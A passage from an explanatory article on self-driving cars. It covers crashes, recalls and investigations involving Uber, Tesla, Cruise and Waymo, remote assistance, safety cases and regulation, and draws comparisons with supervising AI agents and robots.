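| 1.5 seconds | Changed it to "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 seconds | Changed it back to "bicycle", now fully in the car's path, and held back the brakes |
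| 0.2 seconds | Sounded an alarm and began to slow down |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate that she was moving sideways. It predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along her lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The car had plenty of room to stop. Herzberg was roughly 110 metres away when the radar first detected her, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 29 metres. Even 1.2 seconds before impact, immediate braking at that rate would have reduced the collision speed to under 20 mph. But Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency manoeuvre because false alarms had been making the car brake. The test driver was supposed to step in during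 that second, but the car gave no warning until the second was over. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

The driver had been watching a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for weak safety management, including poor supervision of its test drivers, whom it had stopped sending out in pairs a few months earlier. Both findings fit Bainbridge's account of supervision, because Uber had designed a car that depended on its driver to intervene at the last second, but had given her a long, repetitive route on which almost nothing went wrong.

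When Uber resumed testing at the end of 2018, it put two people in each car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Uber's engineers could make such a specific repair because the system was modular and had recorded a label and a predicted path at every step.

### The Benavides verdict

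George McGee made a similar mistake in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. He was using Autopilot in his Tesla Model S when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 mph, continued past the end of the road and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

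McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrides the car's speed control, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let customers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had led them to trust it too much. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

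The verdict is little evidence about the software, because a jury decides who should pay rather than which part failed. It is more relevant to how responsibility is divided. The SAE standard makes the driver of a Level 2 car responsible for watching the road, but the jury still held the manufacturer partly liable for how it had designed and sold a system that relied on the driver.

### Tesla in fog, glare and at red lights

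NHTSA's first inquiry into FSD concerns driving in poor visibility. The agency opened it in October 2024 after a Model Y using the system killed a pedestrian. Three other crashes, all involving Model 3s, also prompted it, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. By March 2026, NHTSA was examining nine crashes and had raised the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage that often precedes a recall. The analysis covers 3.2 million cars.

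Tesla's software is supposed to recognise when glare, fog or dust has degraded the camera images and alert the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it either failed to recognise this or gave the alert immediately before impact. An alert that late was almost useless, given how long drivers take to regain control. The software had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, according to NHTSA's findings as quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

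Tesla improved the detection after the pedestrian's death, but by its own analysis the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. Land Line reports that NHTSA found failures both before and after software updates. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented the company from identifying all such crashes consistently, so there may be more.

Jalopnik blames Tesla's decision to rely on cameras alone. Radar works much better than a camera in fog and glare, so it might well have prevented some of these crashes. But an extra sensor would not be enough by itself. Uber's car had radar and lidar, and detected Herzberg in the dark more than five seconds before hitting her.

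The second inquiry, PE25012, concerns cars that run red lights or drive on the wrong side of the road. It opened as a preliminary evaluation, the stage before an engineering analysis, and covered 2.88 million vehicles. The 58 reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, and in six of the crashes a Tesla entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*. NHTSA also planned to look at railway crossings. By December 2025, it had counted at least 80 violations.

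These six crashes are harder to explain than those in fog, because a supervisor can easily see a red light. The drivers may have been looking away, or they may have seen the light and waited for the car to brake, as several of Volvo's test drivers did with the rubbish bag. The published summary doesn't distinguish between the two.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car that was driving without a supervisor. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her too, and stopped with her underneath. It then moved off again to pull over at the side of the road, and dragged her about 20 feet.

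An engineering firm that Cruise hired found that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact on the side of the car. Cruise's cars were programmed to move out of traffic after a side impact. A camera on the car had recorded the woman's legs, but the software had neither classified nor tracked them. A human driver who felt that bump would almost certainly have kept the car still and got out to look.

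The SAE standard's example of how a Level 4 car should reach a safe state is to pull over and park. This is usually the right response, but in this case it made the injuries worse. A developer therefore has to show that the car can carry out its fallback and that it can recognise when a different one is needed.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise's first accounts of the crash had left out the dragging. The company later recalled 950 cars and changed the software to keep them stationary after such a collision.

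### A fault in 3,067 Waymos

Waymo has issued a series of recalls despite its good crash record.

| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Software update, already installed |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | Software update, already installed |
| Spring 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flood water but didn't stop | No driving where and when floods were likely |
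| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | No freeway driving, then a software update |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after losing sight of a police officer | Software update, already installed |

The first recall followed at least seven low-speed crashes between 2022 and 2024, none of which injured anyone, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*.

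The school-bus recall has the clearest published cause. Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for such a bus, then drove on before the arm had retracted. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's description of the defect, traces this to a software release dated 20 August.

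Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking "priority vehicles" such as buses. The August release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the way and move off to clear the road. The feature had not caused this in earlier versions. The fault appeared only when the feature and the new prediction method worked together, so testing the new method separately might not have revealed it.

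The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) cites an NHTSA estimate that the cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, which comes to roughly 18 million miles over those nine weeks. Some human drivers also ignore school buses, but the release gave 3,067 cars the same fault at about the same time.

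Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The Austin school district had documented 19 cases. NPR quotes the district's letter about a Waymo that drove past a bus while a student "was still in the road". NHTSA then emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at the times the district had requested.

A software update should be able to fix a shared fault in every car. Waymo updated all the affected cars in 12 days, and no authority could correct thousands of human drivers that quickly. But the update seems not to have fixed the problem completely. Austin recorded a 20th case after Waymo said it had fixed the problem, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements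 and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA's and Waymo's statements can both be true if later updates fixed the remaining problems.

### Flooded roads and closed freeways

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove on. The flood swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

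Waymo had no software fix ready, so on the same day it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. An operator that owns its whole fleet can do this within hours, but these limits only help if someone foresees where the danger will be. In May, Waymo paused all service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

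Waymo had also expected freeways to be difficult. When it opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". One of its engineering directors said that roadworks and police activity can be different on freeways, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Those two situations halted the service a year later, at least temporarily.

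NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the first 13 incidents. In Phoenix in April, six cars drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into planned roadworks. Waymo stopped driving on freeways until it had given the cars better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane. Waymo says the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the roadworks, or both.

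These 13 incidents happened on only three days: one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. If the cars had made independent mistakes, the dates would have been much more scattered. More likely, car after car met the same closure and responded the same way, although the filing doesn't give exact locations. The incidents may therefore amount to about three separate software failures, though seven cars still put the people working behind the cones in more danger than one would.

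Elliot Slade, who was a passenger in May, told CBS News that his car sped up among the construction signs and flashing lights and that he thought he was going to die. Police chased the car before it left the highway.

Waymo suspended freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The update was meant to help the cars recognise roadworks, give roadworks a higher priority and slow down whenever they might be driving through them. There were 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars drove into a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame.

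The next day, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder of Interstate 280 to try to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. To do this, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused the first time he saw this, but he slowed down and stayed behind because he could tell that the police car swerving in front of him wasn't racing.

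California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, said the cars' "recurring incursions" into active construction zones were an imminent hazard to the public. The ban covers testing as well as service and will last until Waymo demonstrates an effective correction, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo then withdrew from freeways in its other markets too, the second such withdrawal since the 2025 launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The company told CBS News that it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so its cars there again have a human supervisor.

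In a Level 2 car, the supervising driver would have prevented most of these failures, because a flooded road, a row of cones or a stopped school bus is obvious to an attentive adult, usually with several seconds to spare. The inquiries into Tesla usually include only failures that the driver didn't catch, so we can't conclude from the two lists that Tesla's software handles cones or floods better than Waymo's.

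### A hidden police officer and a power cut

Waymo's other recall of November 2026 followed a collision on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped when an officer signalled to it. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The fullest description is in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a weak source, but Waymo also states in its own summary that the car obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

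In this collision, as with the school buses and the flood, the car at first detected what mattered and responded to it, but then made a wrong decision. An order to stop still applies when the officer is out of sight, and a school bus still has children around it even if a waiting car is in the way. Better cameras or lidar would not have corrected either error.

The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic until the company suspended rides. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and had passed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff answered late.

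A rough calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars each send a request for help once every two hours, or about eight requests a minute in total, and the remote staff can answer 40 a minute. If dark junctions make every moving car send a request once every five minutes, the total jumps to 200 a minute and a queue forms. The queue stops growing only when about 800 cars are standing still, each waiting around 20 minutes, because the 200 still moving then generate just 40 requests a minute. Remote assistance that works well when cars need help at different times can therefore fail when one event affects them all, even if each car behaves as designed.

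Waymo said that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. Under regulations that the California DMV updated in April 2026, officials can close an area to automated vehicles during an emergency, and cars already inside have to leave (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). This also shrinks the operating domain, with the authorities choosing the boundary. The rule might not have helped in December, because many of the cars couldn't get out of the way.

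### How much companies disclose

The official recall form has a space for the cause of the defect, but Waymo left it blank in its filings on school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones. The school-bus filing explains the cause elsewhere, but the flooding filing doesn't explain why a car that had detected deep water kept driving into it. The June filing attributes the freeway incidents to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise roadworks. These are different faults, and an outsider can't tell which one the June update failed to correct.

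Waymo may not know the full answer, since it is hard to find out why a trained network makes a decision. The company also has commercial reasons not to describe its planner in detail. Other developers can learn from the filings that closed lanes are dangerous for driverless cars, but not what kind of training would reduce the danger.

Tesla discloses less. Land Line found 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the visibility inquiry, nearly all fully redacted or containing Tesla's requests for redaction. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths and questioned how much the public could learn from redacted federal records. A system may be on during a fatal crash without having caused it, and determining whether it caused the crash usually requires the redacted details.

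An inquiry can also begin before anyone knows whether the car did anything wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened an investigation (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Waymo said the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*. Braking by that much removes almost 90% of a car's kinetic energy. Waymo also says an attentive human would have hit the child at a higher speed. That may be right, but the comparison comes from the company's own analysis, and a careful driver might already have been going more slowly outside a school.

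Tesla's driverless cars are beginning to face similar questions. A petition, citing three videos, alleges that they break the speed limit in school zones, and NHTSA agreed in October to evaluate it (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). NHTSA is separately examining how Tesla certified the Cybercab. Few driverless Teslas were on the road until recently, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence of how they compare with Waymo's cars.

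## How developers and regulators remove the human supervisor

A human supervisor notices the software's errors, brings the car to safety when something breaks, decides what to do in unusual situations and is responsible for any harm. A developer that removes the supervisor has to give each of these jobs to a machine, a person outside the car or a company.

### Checking the learned planner

Separate software can examine each path the network proposes and reject the dangerous ones. Mobileye's version is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules its engineers published in 2017. The best-known rule sets the smallest gap a car may leave behind the vehicle ahead:

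*d* = *v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *v*₂²/(2*B*)

Here *v*₁ is the car's own speed, *v*₂ the speed of the vehicle ahead and ρ the car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car accelerates at *a* until it responds and then brakes only at *b*, while the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, at *B*. If both travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ at 0.5 seconds, *a* at 2, *b* at 4 and *B* at 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 40 metres. If the car reliably brakes at 6 instead of 4, a gap of 22 metres is enough. Choosing these values is partly a policy decision, because a very cautious car leaves gaps that other drivers cut into.

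Other RSS rules cover cutting in, right of way and places with poor visibility. Mobileye's engineers proved that a car following all of them never causes a collision, given their definition of blame. But the proof assumes that the car has perceived its surroundings correctly, so it doesn't rule out hitting a mattress that the car failed to detect.

A second driving system with its own sensors can catch some of these misses. Suppose each system misses one obstacle in 10,000. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same obstacle once in 100 million. If just 1% of the failures have a shared cause, such as heavy spray or a gap in common training data, both fail about once in a million. The second system therefore helps most when it works differently from the first, which is why NVIDIA's software for Mercedes-Benz pairs an end-to-end network with a conventional driving system.

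A check that rejects too many safe paths is also a problem. At ten paths a second, a false alarm once in a million paths would make a car brake needlessly about every 28 hours, and a fleet of 3,600 cars would have about 130 false alarms an hour in total. Uber was trying to avoid false alarms when it added the one-second pause that contributed to Elaine Herzberg's death.

### Spare brakes and a safe stop

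When power assistance fails in an ordinary car, the driver can usually still brake and steer by using more force. A driverless car has nobody to do this, so it needs backup equipment. Waymo's cars have backup steering, braking and power, and a second computer that can stop the car.

Backup systems protect a car far better when it detects failures quickly. Suppose a car has two independent braking systems, each of which fails on average once in 10,000 hours. If the car detects the first failure and stops within ten seconds, both will fail together about once in 18 billion hours. If the first failure goes undetected for 100 hours, both will fail together about once in 500,000 hours. A fleet of 3,600 cars, each driving 15 hours a day, drives that many hours in just over nine days.

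Developers can respond to a failure in ways other than duplicating parts. Under a June 2026 proposal for the new UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers would describe how each feature responds to a failure, whether by fallback, redundancy, diverse systems or switching some functions off. For example, a car with a blocked camera might finish its trip at low speed.

### Help from a distance

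Remote workers assist the car when its software can't resolve a situation alone. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that the company's agents "provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles", according to SFist's *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). Some agents work in the Philippines. Waymo requires them to hold a car or van licence, checks their driving and criminal records, and tests them for drugs at random. Senator Ed Markey objected that the agents' information could be out of date and that using them could create cybersecurity weaknesses.

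An agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and may choose a lane or propose a path, which the car's software can accept or refuse. Tangermann fairly argues in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* that agents still make major decisions about where the car goes. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2026 that an agent had wrongly told a Waymo in Austin that a school bus's signals were off, and the car drove past the bus.

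Waymo told Markey later in February that about 70 agents were on duty at any time, for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars. With more than 40 cars each, the agents could not have watched them all continuously. At the rates Waymo reported in California for the third quarter, agents there help a stopped car about 85 times an hour. A staff of this size can manage that unless many requests arrive together, as they did in the San Francisco power cut. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports that representatives in Washington have since proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

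Tesla told regulators that its remote staff may also drive a car below 10 mph, to reposition it or get it out of a difficult spot. Self Driving Cars 360 reports that at least two Tesla robotaxis crashed in Austin while a remote operator was driving, both at low speed and with a safety monitor on board. The details became public when Tesla stopped redacting its accounts of 17 incidents. Remote driving depends on the connection from moment to moment, a weakness that remote advice mostly avoids. At 10 mph, a car travels more than two metres during a half-second delay.

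### Answering for a crash

The driver of a supervised car is normally responsible for a crash, although the jury in Benavides v. Tesla assigned a third of the blame to Tesla. When one company owns the car, runs the service and wrote the software, as is the case with Waymo, there is little doubt that the company is the one to sue.

Victims may still find it harder to win their cases. After an ordinary crash, they have to show that the driver was careless, but if there is no driver, they may have to prove that the software was defective, which can require experts whose fees exceed the cost of the damage. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman have proposed that courts hold a "computer driver" to the same duty of care as a person and make the manufacturer liable for any breach.

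Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for each authorised self-driving vehicle. A person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays crash victims first and can then recover the money from the manufacturer. The 2024 Act also restricts the marketing of driver assistance as self-driving. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

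### Two routes to an empty driver's seat

Waymo and Tesla removed their supervisors in different ways.

| Stage | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision on city streets | Paid test drivers | Customers, from 2020 |
| First public taxi rides with staff on board | Phoenix area, December 2018 | Austin, June 2025 |
| First public rides without staff on board | Phoenix area, October 2020 | Austin, January 2026 |
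| Public rides in a car with no steering wheel | None | Austin, September 2026 |
| Distance without a supervisor | 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026 | 3.1 million miles by 18 October 2026 |

In a new city, Waymo usually starts with specialists at the wheel, then gives driverless rides to employees and finally to the public. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company decides when to move to the next stage, covering the vehicle's hardware, its driving behaviour and daily operations. Nebot and Berrio Perez say that numerical performance thresholds govern the expansion. Waymo has published the kinds of evidence it considers but not the thresholds, so outsiders can't check whether it met them in a given city.

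The best argument for removing the supervisor in stages is that each stage tests nearly the same arrangement as the next, while exposing few people if it goes wrong. Waymo's record of far fewer injury crashes than human drivers supports this approach. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted by Fortune (2026), wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. His caution still applies to new cities and to deaths, but it seems too strong for injury crashes in the areas where Waymo has the most experience. Testing in stages doesn't find every fault, though. Waymo gave employees driverless freeway rides for more than a year before admitting the public, and closed lanes still forced it off freeways in 2026.

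Tesla's approach also has advantages. Customers pay for the cars that collect its data, and they drive them on all kinds of roads. Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that Waymo's hardware costs ten times as much per car as Tesla's, so Tesla could expand much faster if cameras alone proved to be enough.

Tesla's early robotaxi service in Austin gave reasons to doubt that the cars were ready to drive without human monitors on board. Hetzner (2025), in *‘Elon is gambling’*, described a near-accident involving an oncoming train and quoted a person who tracks Tesla's software as saying it was nowhere near safe enough to remove the monitors. Tesla began removing them from some cars about six months later. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (February 2026) calculated that the robotaxis crashed at least 3.5 times as often as human drivers, even after allowing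 for unreported human crashes. This is weak evidence about driverless Teslas, because most of those miles were driven with a monitor on board and robotaxis must report even very light contact.

Tesla's first safety report on its driverless rides is more useful. It covers 22 January to 18 October 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026).

| Type of crash | Tesla's estimate for human drivers over 3.1 million miles | Tesla's count |
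|---|---|---|
| Injury | 9.1 | 0 |
| Airbag deployment | 4.1 | 0 |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 0.52 | 0 |

If Tesla's estimates are right, average drivers would have had about a 2% chance of covering that distance without an airbag crash. This is good early evidence that the cars have fewer such crashes than people driving in the same areas. The pedestrian figure is almost uninformative, because average drivers would have had a 59% chance of the same result.

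Tesla's injury figure includes only crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact. It leaves out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, even though an occupant of the vehicle that hit the SUV went to hospital. Waymo counts its injury crashes regardless of who caused them, so the two companies' totals aren't comparable.

Tesla's record is also recent. Its cars had driven 380,000 miles without a supervisor by July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*), and they drove about two thirds of the 3.1 million total after 3 September. Of the 3.1 million miles, 68% were in Austin and only 113,000 were in rain.

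Tesla's billions of supervised miles may well have improved its software, but the company still had to go through the later stages. It began in one city with staff on board, added cities one at a time and kept remote staff on hand. It went from monitored to unmonitored public rides in about seven months, compared with 22 for Waymo, but it also started about six and a half years later, when better AI methods were available.

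### The argument a developer has to make

Before the first ride without a supervisor, developers have no crash record from such rides to justify it. They instead write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim such as "this car is acceptably safe without a driver on these streets, at up to 45 mph". They divide this claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one.

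For an unprotected left turn, one smaller claim might be that the car detects oncoming vehicles early enough. Detection tests at various distances would support this claim, but only for the weather in which the developer ran them. Another claim might be that the car can stop safely if its main computer fails halfway through the turn. A reviewer can then look for missing evidence, such as a test of the backup computer while another car is approaching.

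UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, lists what a safety case for an automated vehicle should address. It does not set a required crash rate or prescribe a particular test. Under the standard, developers should choose measurements that would reveal a false assumption once the cars are in use. For example, if a safety case relies on cars rarely needing remote help, the developer should track requests for help and review the safety case when they increase.

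A safety case can also end up justifying a decision already made. An RAF Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the danger. Independent reviewers who are free to reject a safety case reduce this risk, but they need data that companies seldom publish.

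### Where the law draws the line

International vehicle rules distinguish systems mainly by what the human must do. In 2024, governments adopted UN rules for supervised assistance, now known as Regulation 171. The rules took effect that September, as Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN* had said they would. They require the driver to watch the road throughout and the car to monitor whether the driver is doing so.

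Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers conditional automation on motorways. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins an emergency stop. The first version applied up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

Tesla's FSD (Supervised), which the Dutch authority approved in April 2026, is a supervised system because the driver remains responsible. Tesla needed exemptions for features the ordinary rules did not allow, including lane changes that the car starts by itself on motorways and longer periods without a reminder to hold the wheel. To support the exemptions, Tesla reported 99% fewer minor collisions during motorway lane changes than when people drove its cars by hand. The software probably accounts for only part of this difference, because people may change lanes by hand to dodge a hazard,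 which is riskier than a planned manoeuvre, and drivers using the system could stop a bad lane change. The approval did not cover the whole European Union, and Tesla was still waiting for wider clearance in October, according to Tesla Mag.

The newest UN rules, adopted on 24 June 2026, cover cars that drive without a supervisor. They require a safety case, an audited safety management system, data recorders and continued monitoring after launch, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Japan's representative said the rules rely more on this evidence than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That suits learned systems, which could pass a fixed list of tests and still fail on a small variation. The rules also require the car to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, which is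 difficult for regulators to judge because nobody knows the crash rate of competent, attentive drivers as a group.

Countries adopted identical rules under two treaties, but only the 1958 agreement obliges its members to accept one another's approvals, so the vote did not create a single world market. The United States, China and Canada voted under the other treaty, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, which quotes an official who expected the rules to take effect in January 2027. A July article from Connected Automated Driving gives a date about a month after its publication, but January fits better with the six months that the 1958 agreement allows for objections. The FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated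 Driving Systems Adopted*.

Developers in California need approval in stages to remove the driver. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and public deployment, and a second agency regulates passenger services. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) notes that Tesla leaves its Bay Area rides out of its driverless mileage because they still need a safety driver. State law doesn't require every company to use a safety driver, since Waymo has permits to operate there without one.

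### The Cybercab's missing pedals

American federal rules mostly regulate the vehicle, not how well it drives, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. NHTSA opened an audit of the Cybercab on 3 September 2026, the day Tesla began offering rides in it in Austin. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the audit covers 1,000 vehicles. The agency wants to know how far Tesla's certification relied on its decision that certain standards don't apply to a car with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors.

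Tesla could have asked for an exemption, which allows up to 2,500 non-compliant vehicles a year. Zoox petitioned NHTSA for one and won approval in July (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, has said the limit wouldn't apply to the Cybercab. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety doesn't think the car could meet any reasonable reading of the standards (Outlook Business, *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*). NHTSA is rewriting standards on brake pedals, mirrors and other equipment, but says the existing ones apply until it finishes (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification*).

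The audit could restrict the Cybercab even if it drives perfectly, or clear it without examining its driving. The Cybercab's crash record covers only about two months, in which Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* counts eight reported crashes. Four happened in driverless service at roughly 5 mph or less and caused light damage. The other four happened in faster tests with a driver on board, and two of those caused injuries. These counts can't show which arrangement is safer, because the speeds and roads were so different.

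Tesla extended Cybercab rides to Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). It has also offered the car to selected private buyers for $29,990 plus $299 a month, according to Sinkewicz's *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale* (2026). A private owner has no control room and cannot take over the driving, because the car has no steering wheel or pedals. Musk said in December that Tesla staff move stuck cars remotely and that the software to let owners do so was unfinished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Owners of Tesla's other cars still have only the supervised software. In October, Tesla expected to switch on the unsupervised version for some customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027, according to Engadget's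 *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year* (2026).

### Robots and software agents

Some writers use driving to predict what will happen with other learned systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability (whether a system can do a task) from reliability (whether it does so nearly every time). They expect the gap between the two to slow the use of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes only about 61% of 50-step tasks. To complete 99% of them, it would have to get 99.98% of steps right.

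Nebot and Berrio Perez are more hopeful, and suggest that the methods behind end-to-end driving may extend to humanoid robots. Similar training methods could well make robots capable sooner, but the robots might still not be reliable enough to work without supervision.

Most software mistakes are much easier to undo than a crash. A programmer can run an agent's code in an isolated copy of the system, test it and discard it if it fails. A reviewer can also take an hour to decide whether to accept the code, whereas a driver may have a second to react. An agent with a modest error rate can therefore be useful years before a car with the same error rate could go without a driver. An agent's mistakes are more like a crash when it sends money, deletes the only copy of a file or changes a system that people are using. Karpathy argued similarly in his interview with Patel that mistakes in important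 software can also do serious harm, such as exposing the personal data of millions of people.

Robots often have the advantage of being slower and lighter than cars. A 70 kg robot walking at 1 metre per second has 35 joules of kinetic energy, while a two-tonne car at 15 metres per second has 225,000. A slow robot on wheels can usually stop safely. But a two-legged robot may fall over if it loses power, and one holding a pan of hot oil or helping someone out of bed can't always stop safely, so designers of such robots also face the fallback problem.

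The findings on drivers probably also apply to people who supervise agents. Someone who has approved 100 sensible requests may approve the next without reading it, much as Tesla drivers learned to respond to reminders without watching the road more. A developer can reduce this risk by having the agent ask for approval only before actions that are hard to reverse.

Driving also has a long public record of how often people fail at it, which many other tasks lack. Police and insurers have counted crashes for decades, so a developer can roughly define "as safe as a human" as a number of crashes per million miles. Few organisations know how often their staff delete the wrong file or send a payment to the wrong account, so a developer who wants to remove the human reviewer from such work may first have to measure how well people do it.
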